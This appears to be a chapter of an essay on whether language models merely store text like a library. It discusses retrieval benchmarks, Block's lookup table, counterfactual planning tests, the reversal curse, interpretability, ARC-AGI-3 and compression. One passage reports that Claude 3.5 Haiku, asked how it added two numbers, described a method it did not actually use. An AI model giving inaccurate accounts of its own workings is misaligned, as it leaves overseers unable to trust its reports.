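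BrowseComp can't show why one system beats another, because each may use a different search engine on a web that changes daily. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model to find web pages that supported each known answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking the pages. This left 830 questions. The researchers also added many misleading pages on similar subjects, bringing the total to 100,195 documents.

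They then tried different readers with different search tools. One tool was BM25, a standard method that matches keywords. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that matches passages by meaning. Each search returned the opening of five documents. These are the percentages of questions that some of the models answered correctly:

| Model | Keyword search | Neural search | Searches per question (neural) |
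|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably score higher. The selection of questions may also favour OpenAI's models slightly, since o3 had to be able to find the supporting pages. But such a bias is far too small to explain all the differences, because accuracy ranges from 10% to 70% depending on the model, even with the same documents and the same neural search.

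Chen and colleagues also tested the search tools without a reader, by entering each full question as a query. A single keyword search that returned 100 documents found 4.7% of the pages needed as evidence. GPT-5 found 61.7% with the same keyword tool, averaging about 23 searches of five results each, or at most about 116 results per question. The documents and index were the same and the number of results was similar, so nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-5 writing better queries and using what it had read to write the next one.

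When given the right documents without having to search, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Qwen can evidently read well enough, but it searched too little, averaging less than one search per question even though its instructions told it to use the tool. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20B also did better when it searched more. With neural search, its score rose from 13.4% on the low-effort setting, where it made about two searches per question, to 34.6% on the high-effort setting, where it made about 24. More effort also gives a model more time to reason, so we can't credit the whole gain to extra searching.

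Deciding when to stop searching also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Chen and colleagues had the models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, then compared that confidence with how often the answers were right. With neural search, the average gap was 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 55 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 usually stopped after about nine searches.

Chen and colleagues added educational web pages to the store until it held about 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times as many as before. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with neural search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. The researchers tried this with only two of the weakest models, and most of the new pages had nothing to do with the questions. For these models, the much broader store helped little and sometimes lowered scores.

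BrowseComp tests only whether a model can find answers that are already on the web, even if a reader needs about six documents to establish one. So a high score doesn't show that the model can solve problems whose answers nobody has written down.

### The unit to judge

A chatbot can tell a person with bad kidneys which painkiller to take, and a library can't. The chatbot stores knowledge in a model's weights or a search index instead of books, and it also adds a reader that can use what is stored. Either difference could explain its advantage, since a pharmacist in the same library could also have answered the question. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a language model contains something much more impressive than a library does.

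People who draw the strong conclusion from the argument from precedent make the reverse mistake, because they compare stored knowledge that no one is reading with a system that includes a reader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about advanced AI, has made the related point that a library is inert until a machine can read it.

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. Researchers can measure what a reader contributes by keeping the store fixed and changing the reader, as BrowseComp-Plus does when it gives GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B the same documents. To measure what a search tool contributes, they can keep the same reader and change the tool. They could do the same with people by sending a pharmacist and a history teacher to the same medical library, or one pharmacist to two different libraries.

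Even then, we can't generally divide the credit between the reader and the search tool, because the value of a better tool can depend on the reader. In BrowseComp-Plus, replacing keyword search with neural search added about 21 percentage points to GPT-4.1's score, 14 to GPT-5's and 7 to Qwen3-32B's. A weak reader hardly used the better tool, and GPT-5 could partly make up for a bad one by searching more cleverly.

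So the sensible unit to judge depends on the question. A person deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for medical advice should judge the chatbot together with its search engine and their own ability to spot a bad answer. An employer wondering whether the chatbot could do a researcher's job should judge it with its search engine but without a person's help. Someone who wants to know how capable the model itself is should give it the same documents and tools as its rivals, human or machine, and compare the results.

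Language models that answer without searching are harder to judge because the store and the reader are the same set of weights. Chen and colleagues ran the search tools alone to measure how much of an answer was already there, but you can't remove the reader from these models. A correct answer might come from a sentence the model memorised or from something it worked out, and the two can look the same.

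## Retrieval, lookup tables and how to tell whether an answer was stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could chat for an hour as sensibly as a person but would still have "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which at least one party makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

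A *lookup table* is a list that pairs each possible input with a stored output. Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation this way, and suggests that its programmers could write whatever his Aunt Bertha would have answered. If the machine makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until you learn that he got the trick from a comic book. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside the system, so a test of conversation can't be enough to establish intelligence.

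The machine is the extreme case of premise 3 of the argument from precedent, because it seems to think but is a store of other people's sentences.

### Why nobody could build the table

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them:

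number of conversations = (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one conversation, there would be enough atoms for all 10⁷⁵ five-sentence conversations, but not for all 10⁹⁰ six-sentence ones. Block points out that a branching tree would avoid a lot of duplication. The programmers would then need only one reply to each remark, so only the human's fifty sentences would add branches, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ of them. The largest version of Llama 3 has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights. Even with one weight per sentence, it couldn't store a reply to each of the 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks.

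So no language model is Block's machine. A model that replies sensibly to sentences nobody has typed before must use the same weights for many different inputs. This doesn't answer Block, who is attacking a definition of intelligence and needs his machine only to be logically possible. (He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons could keep the records.)

It doesn't fully answer a sceptic about language models either. People ask only a tiny fraction of the questions they could ask, and many of them ask the same ones, so a much smaller table could cover them. Block proposes a machine that stores relatively few conversations and otherwise falls back on tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father". Careful critics suspect that language models are something like this hybrid.

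Some AI researchers would deny by definition that Block's machine is intelligent. Newell and Simon, for example, thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues the opposite, that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence.

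Block's machine can do only tasks whose solutions its programmers have written down, and it has no stored replies left when the hour is up. An examiner can therefore expose a lookup table by asking for something that can't be in it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls that Alan Turing compared his own test to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Examiners find this out by changing the question, and researchers have tested language models in the same way.

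### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (2023) that language models do *approximate retrieval*. A database returns exactly the record that matches a request, while a language model may not reproduce its training text, though it memorises some passages word for word, and it returns something even when nothing matches. He thinks people mistake this for reasoning because the training corpus is so large that it contains something close to most of what they ask.

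One of his arguments is that a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, so it can't be doing the long search that some planning problems need. This is a good argument about a model that answers immediately, but a much weaker one about a model that first writes thousands of tokens of working, because that model spends longer on harder problems.

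Kambhampati's group tested the claim with Blocksworld, an old puzzle from AI research in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 small puzzles of this sort, then the same puzzles with misleading words, so that the hand "attacks" a block instead of picking it up. The prompt explained the rules in the new vocabulary and the logic was identical. A conventional planning program solved every puzzle in either version. The models did worse:

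| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without long reasoning | 62.6% | under 5% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Llama's drop is hard to explain unless the model relied heavily on familiar text about stacking blocks. People would also find the misleading version harder, but I doubt that anyone working patiently with a pencil would fail nineteen times in twenty.

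OpenAI had trained o1-preview to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and it solved over half of the misleading puzzles. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings of letters, which no web page could have explained, it still solved 37.3%. It solved only about 24% of puzzles that needed at least twenty steps. The group treated o1 as a new class of system, the "large reasoning model" of their title. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa et al., 2025) found GPT-5 competitive with a strong conventional planner on standard problems. Disguising the names still lowered every tested model's score, though by less than earlier studies had reported.

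*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the rules as well as the words. Its eleven tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and addition in base 9. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. So 35 + 48 is 84, because 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. A table of ordinary sums would give 83. The researchers separately checked whether the models had understood each altered rule.

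GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the normal ones. This puts it somewhere between a pure lookup table, which would have failed the altered tasks completely, and a system with a fully general grasp of addition, which would have lost little accuracy. Human chess players would also blunder if someone swapped their knights and bishops, although they could work out legal moves given time.

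Researchers also disagree about how much these failures show. Some found that GPT-4 struggled with letter puzzles when they scrambled the order of the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the puzzles required counting positions in a list accurately, which language models do badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them. A failure on an altered task may therefore come from a weakness in some small step, and it doesn't prove that the model had stored its correct answers to the normal task.

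### Facts that run one way

Models look most like a store when they recall facts, but a model trained on a fact in one order may fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called "Abyssal Melodies". When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 could supply the name from a reworded description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

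"The Reversal Curse" found the same pattern in real facts about celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name her son when given her name.

The training procedure explains this. Training on a sentence that begins with a composer and ends with a title makes the title more likely after the composer's name, but doesn't make the name more likely after the title. A search engine can find the page from either one, because its index lists the page under both. In this respect parametric memory is worse than an index, and we'd expect someone who had understood the sentence to make the connection in either direction.

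Later work suggests that the fault lies in how models store facts, not in how they use them. Berglund and colleagues had already noted that a model can reverse a fact in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) confirmed this in controlled tests. It also found that models learned facts more flexibly when the training text included implications written out by a model, including the reversals.

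In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It was better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, but worse at supplying the line after. So the reversal curse seems to depend on predicting text in one direction.

### Tracing answers to training documents

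In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used *influence functions*, which estimate how much the probability of a model's answer would have changed if one training document had counted for slightly more. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 questions that needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

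| How often the answer appeared in the most influential documents | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-weight model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion-weight model | 37% | 0% |

The models mostly relied on different documents for different factual questions, as we'd expect if they had to have read each fact somewhere. For the mathematical questions, a document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or code. The models seem to have learned a method from many examples and then applied it to the numbers they were given.

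The 5 million documents are a small sample of what the models read, so the answers to some of the mathematical questions may have been in documents outside the sample. The same is true of the factual questions, though, so sampling alone doesn't explain the contrast. Two more serious limits are that the mathematics was at school level and that influence functions only approximate what retraining the model would show. Also, a library holds formulas for slopes, but a reader has to do the calculation to get a slope, so storing a method in a form that runs is already different from storing a description of it.

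### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked at what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answers. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

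The researchers built a simplified copy of the model that breaks its internal activity into *features*, patterns that people can often interpret. They found a group of features that was active for Texas, suppressed it in the original model, and added the features that another prompt had activated for California. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". Adding features for Georgia instead gave "Atlanta", and adding features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople".

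If the model had only a stored entry linking the whole question to Austin, changing Texas to California halfway through should not have produced Sacramento. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses an intermediate step. The model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, and it uses both mechanisms in the same answer.

Chaining even two lookups like this lets a model answer far more questions than it stores facts. Suppose it has learned which state each of 1,000 cities is in, and 20 facts about each of 50 states. With those 2,000 stored facts, it can answer 20,000 questions such as "what is the capital of the state containing this city?" A table of complete answers would need 20,000 entries.

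The evidence comes from a company studying its own model, and the simplified copy doesn't capture everything the model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas result is stronger evidence than most work of this kind because they changed the middle step and got the answer they predicted.

### Chollet's store of programs

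In *How I Think About LLM Prompt Engineering* (2023), the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet describes a language model as a store of programs, which fits the slope problems well. When asked to rewrite a paragraph as a sea shanty, the model retrieves something like a "sea shanty" program and runs it on the paragraph. It can also blend programs, so it can produce sea shanties about tax law that nobody has written. On this view, the model retrieves a method and uses it to produce a new answer.

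Chollet doesn't consider this intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. If two people become equally good at a card game, but one needed three rounds of practice and the other three thousand, the first was much more intelligent about acquiring the skill. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he thinks the rush to build ever larger models blurred this distinction between memorised skill and general intelligence.

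His definition makes breadth nearly useless as a sign of intelligence, because anyone can increase a model's breadth by training it more. It also implies that a model can be highly capable without being very intelligent. If a model has programs for most of what an accountant does, a client may not care how many examples the model needed to learn them.

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1), to match his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations.

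The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes what happened next in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models that answered without first reasoning scored badly however large they grew, and still did in March 2026. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. The foundation takes this as evidence that the earlier models could only memorise and interpolate, and that the reasoning models have some ability to adapt. It also thinks that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and have a way to check their answers, whereas human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge in this way. That seems too generous to humans, since someone who knows no chemistry can't reason very far about a chemical reaction.

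The foundation suspects that developers have since trained frontier models on ARC-style tasks, perhaps unintentionally. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning paired the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the standard ARC colours, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Keeping the test tasks private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar tasks, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. After that much practice, a model may need to adapt very little when given a private task.

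### Games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* replaces the puzzles with small video games, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, makes one move and sees what changes. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, so that general knowledge would be of little help, and they tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also checked that random play couldn't beat any level after the first within a million moves.

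A player's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026), a paper on exploring unknown environments, describes the penalty for extra moves as quadratic. If a person needs 20 moves on a level and a model needs 40, the model gets (20/40)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 fully private ones for competitions.

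People can solve every game. When the games were released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's April rescoring. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score is the one to compare with earlier results. It comes from the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Astra scored up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep going.

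| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 percentage points to the score. The weights were the same, so those points depended on work the model did during the game. The higher setting also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needs fewer moves when it reasons more about each one.

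The harness dispute began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the low official scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' complaint that Astra's top score relied on scaffolding that rival developers can't use.

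This matters for ranking companies, but much less for premise 3. A harness that preserves reasoning lets a model remember what it has learned about the current game, but doesn't supply stored answers. The games were private and their designers had tried to make them unfamiliar, so even 62.7% is far higher than we'd expect from a system that could only retrieve solutions.

A stronger reason for caution is that developers may have trained Astra on huge numbers of similar games, since the public ones show the format. The foundation raised the same concern about its earlier tests. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, presumably with the Provider Adapter, since such efficiency wouldn't fit a score of 62.7%. This isn't enough to show that Astra meets Chollet's standard, because his definition also counts the experience a system brings to a task,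 while the score counts only moves within the game. If Astra practised on a million games beforehand, it was much less efficient than a person who had played a few dozen.

According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It may have learned how to do that from practice games, but it would then have retrieved a general way of investigating games and still discovered the particular rules for itself, which no catalogue does. ARC Prize also says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because its games, unlike the world, are closed and predictable.

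### Which answers come close to lookup

A single answer can combine lookup and calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated that the total was somewhere in the low nineties. Another used "lookup-table features", which in effect store the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. A child who has memorised that 6 + 9 = 15 also uses a stored fact in a longer calculation, and we don't say that the child looked up 36 + 59. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, so its explanation did not show how it had reached the answer.

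The answers closest to lookup are single facts that many documents state, such as the capital of Texas or the name of a film star's mother. Evidence from training documents and from reversed facts supports this. The general advice that people with bad kidneys should avoid ibuprofen is probably also close to lookup, because so many medical pages repeat it.

Applying a familiar method to new details is further from lookup. The training corpus contains thousands of explanations of slopes, but not the slope of a line through two newly made-up points. The method came from other people, which is a fair criticism, but most human students also learn it from others. Success on such problems shows some capability, though its limits appear when the setting changes, as they did when the blocks in Blocksworld were given misleading names.

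Lookup helps least in the ARC-AGI-3 games, because the right move depends on how the game responded a few moments earlier, and no training document can contain that response. A model might have stored a strategy for exploring games, but it still has to find out how each one works.

A broad quiz mostly tests single facts, so premise 3 comes closest to being true of the breadth that first impresses people about language models. The strong conclusion, that models are only stores of text, also requires premise 3 to be true of answers that aren't single facts. The evidence for that was fairly good in 2023, when changing a few words could ruin a model's plan, but it has become much weaker since developers began training models to reason before they answer.

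## Compression as a mark of understanding

The weights of Llama 3's largest version would fit on one large laptop drive, while its training corpus would fill dozens. A language model therefore can't store its training text the way a library stores books. Some researchers think that compressing so much text into so little space forces a model to understand it. If they are right, compression separates language models from libraries and undermines premise 3, that a model has the same kind of breadth as a library.

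*Compression* means representing data in fewer bits. It is *lossless* if you can recover the original exactly, as with a zip file, and *lossy* if you can't, as with a JPEG photograph. People who argue about language models often switch between the two meanings without saying so.

### Why predicting text is compressing it

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely words takes ten questions, because each answer halves the number of words left. So an event with a probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2, such as a coin toss, costs 1 bit. The general rule is

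cost in bits = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability of the event. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that, on average, no lossless code can do better than this. Morse code uses a rough version of the idea when it gives the common letter E a single dot and the rare letter Q four symbols.

Apart from using logarithms to base 2 instead of base e, this is the penalty that a language model receives in training.

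*Arithmetic coding* turns these bit counts into a real file. The sender and the receiver run identical copies of a model. They start with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divide them among the possible next words in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose the first word is "avoid", which the model gave a probability of 1/2, and its share is the upper half, from 0.5 to 1. The next word, "ibuprofen", has a probability of 1/4, and its share is the lowest quarter of that half, from 0.5 to 0.625. Every number in this range begins 0.100 in binary, so the sender transmits 100. The receiver sees that the number lies in the upper half and writes "avoid", then runs the model again, sees that the number lies in the lowest quarter of that half, and writes "ibuprofen". The message took three bits, one for "avoid" and two for "ibuprofen".

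Longer texts narrow the range further, and the file's length is within about two bits of the sum of the bits each word requires. A model that predicts better therefore produces a smaller file. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, training directly reduces the average length of this code, so learning to predict text and learning to compress it are the same task.

Conversely, a compression program can be used to make predictions. If adding "ibuprofen" to a text lengthens the compressed file by 8 bits and adding "aspirin" lengthens it by 10, the program in effect assigns "ibuprofen" four times the probability of "aspirin".

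### Language models against gzip

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compared how well language models and gzip compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia from 2006. Gzip is a standard program that replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and gives frequent symbols short codes. The models could handle only 2,048 bytes at a time, so the researchers cut the text into chunks of that length. They also ran gzip on the whole file, where it could find more repetition.

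| Compressor | Compressed size, as a share of the original | The same, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| gzip, in chunks | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Small model, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, compressed the text to about a quarter of the size gzip did. But decompressing the file requires Chinchilla, which takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, or 140 times as much as the original text. Counting the model's size, it would have to compress about 580 GB of similar text at these rates before it beat gzip. Its training data also included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage may come from training on the same articles.

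The results on images are harder to attribute to memorization. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale pieces of photographs to 48.0% of their original size, according to the main results table (the abstract gives 43.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. The training corpus is unlikely to have contained these photographs written out as text, so Chinchilla must have picked up the regularities of each piece while compressing it. The small model, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the same images.

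None of the programs could shrink random data, because compression always depends on finding some pattern. Much of the disagreement about understanding concerns which patterns a system must find to count as understanding something.

### How much text the weights can hold

Recovering every word of a text compressed with a language model requires both the model and the extra bits that correct its predictions. Developers release the weights without those bits, so a released model is a lossy version of its training corpus. How much is lost depends on how much the weights can hold.

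In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorize by training models on random strings. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. If a token takes 11 bits to encode with no knowledge of the string and 7 bits using the trained model's predictions, the model has remembered 4 bits about it. The researchers added up these differences over larger and larger sets of strings until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

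The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, and Meta's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text. So:

capacity = 405 billion weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 1.46 trillion bits ≈ 180 GB

training text = 15 trillion tokens × 3.94 characters ≈ 59 trillion characters ≈ 60 TB

The weights could hold about 0.3% of the text, or a tenth of a bit per token. A compressed copy of the text is a fairer comparison, since nobody needs to store it raw. Even compressed to 8.3% of its size, the rate Chinchilla achieves, the corpus would take up about 5 TB, 27 times what the weights could hold. So the model can't have kept most of its training corpus word for word.

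The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is an extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues' published table of capacities stops at models with about 7 million weights and Llama 3.1 is nearly 60,000 times larger. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and a model that could use all 16 for memory would still hold only about 810 GB. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 TB on disk, which seems too low for ordinary text because it allows less than half a byte per token. Even so, the 180 GB implied by 3.6 bits per weight would be under 3% of that.

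The average is a tenth of a bit per token, but the distribution is very uneven. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models reproduce some of their training text exactly, and do so more often when the model is larger, the passage appears more times in the corpus, or the prompt includes more of it. A model can probably recite the opening of a famous speech because thousands of websites quote it.

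The calculation rules out a word-for-word copy of the corpus, but it leaves room for a very large store of facts. English Wikipedia's 5 billion words take up roughly 30 GB as plain text, so 180 GB of weights could in principle hold all of it several times over. The web is also repetitive. If a thousand pages tell people with kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen, a model that stores the advice once has compressed those pages enormously without understanding why the drug harms kidneys.

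### The case that compression forces understanding

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". A string such as ABABAB has a short description, "repeat AB", because it has a pattern, while a random string has no description shorter than itself. Similarly, a table of every sum of two six-digit numbers would have hundreds of billions of entries, but a program that adds takes up only a few lines. The best way to fit the table into a small space would be to work out how addition works.

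Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, describe how Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea that compression is a mark of understanding to language models. Sutskever argues that text is a projection of the world, so a system that predicts text very well must have learned something about the world that produced it. In his example, predicting the name a detective announces as the murderer takes more than knowing that butlers are popular culprits. A reader has to keep track of the lies, motives and alibis in that particular story.

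If a story has six suspects and a model gives each an equal chance, encoding the murderer's name takes 2.6 bits. If the model has worked out the answer and gives the right name a probability of 0.9, it takes about 0.15 bits. Training therefore rewards the detective work by roughly 2.4 bits, a tiny part of the total for a whole novel. The model could also save those bits in other ways. It might remember a plot summary from elsewhere in the corpus, or learn that authors like to pick the least suspicious guest, so a low penalty on the name doesn't show that it solved the mystery.

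Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes a related argument in interviews. He says a model has to fit a huge amount of knowledge into relatively few connections, and can do so efficiently by storing what different subjects have in common only once. He often describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that both are chain reactions, although their energies and timescales differ greatly. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and in a bomb, more neutrons split more atoms, which release more neutrons. Hinton thinks models find many such analogies as they compress knowledge, including some that no person has noticed.

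One good answer to one question is weak evidence for this, particularly since other people may have written down the same comparison. But the general mechanism is plausible, and Morris and colleagues found some experimental support for it. When they trained small models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they were full. As the researchers added more text, the models kept less about each passage and began to learn reusable patterns. Lack of space did push these models from memorising towards generalising, but only in the sense of predicting unfamiliar text of the same kind, which a model can do fairly well by learning grammar and style.

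### A photocopier, a zip file and an encyclopedia

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against treating a language model's compression as a mark of understanding. His essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", published in *The New Yorker* in February 2023, begins with workers at a German construction company who photocopied a floor plan in 2013 and found that three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres. The copier saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a page once and reusing them, and it had reused one label for all three rooms. The copy was sharp, so the mistake was hard to spot.

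Chiang thinks that ChatGPT does something similar with the web. It keeps much of the information but not the exact words, and it fills the gaps with something plausible. This also explains why people find it impressive. A student who recites the textbook may have memorized it, while one who puts it in her own words seems to have understood it. ChatGPT can't recite most of its training text, so it has to paraphrase, and we credit it with an understanding that we would never attribute to a search engine that returned exact quotations.

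He agreed that understanding is a good way to compress, and that the best way to store a million worked sums is to write a calculator program. But he argued that GPT-3 evidently hadn't done this, because its accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. That evidence is now out of date, since later models solve competition problems far harder than long addition. But his warning about paraphrase still holds, because a lossy store would paraphrase whether or not it understood anything.

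The other objections are examples of things that compress information but plainly don't understand it. Gzip shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size, and encyclopedias compress too, as Qadri and colleagues point out. A short article on kidney disease may stand in for thousands of research papers.

The encyclopedia is the more awkward example for people who think that compression proves understanding. Somebody had to understand kidneys to write the article about them, but the article contains only the result of that understanding. So a well-compressed text can be good evidence that somebody understood its subject without being evidence that the text itself does.

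A language model doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because no editor read the 15 trillion tokens and decided what to keep. If compressing them required any grasp of the subject, that grasp can only be in the weights. A computer can also run the weights on a question nobody has asked before, which it can't do with a printed page. This difference from an encyclopedia matters only if the model had to grasp the subject, and gzip shows that some compression doesn't require that.

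### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann try to say which kinds of compression show understanding. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler condensed the records into three laws. An ingenious stenographer who rewrote Brahe's catalogue in shorthand would also compress it, but would learn nothing about the planets.

They compare such cases by counting the length of the model along with what remains to be written down:

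total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

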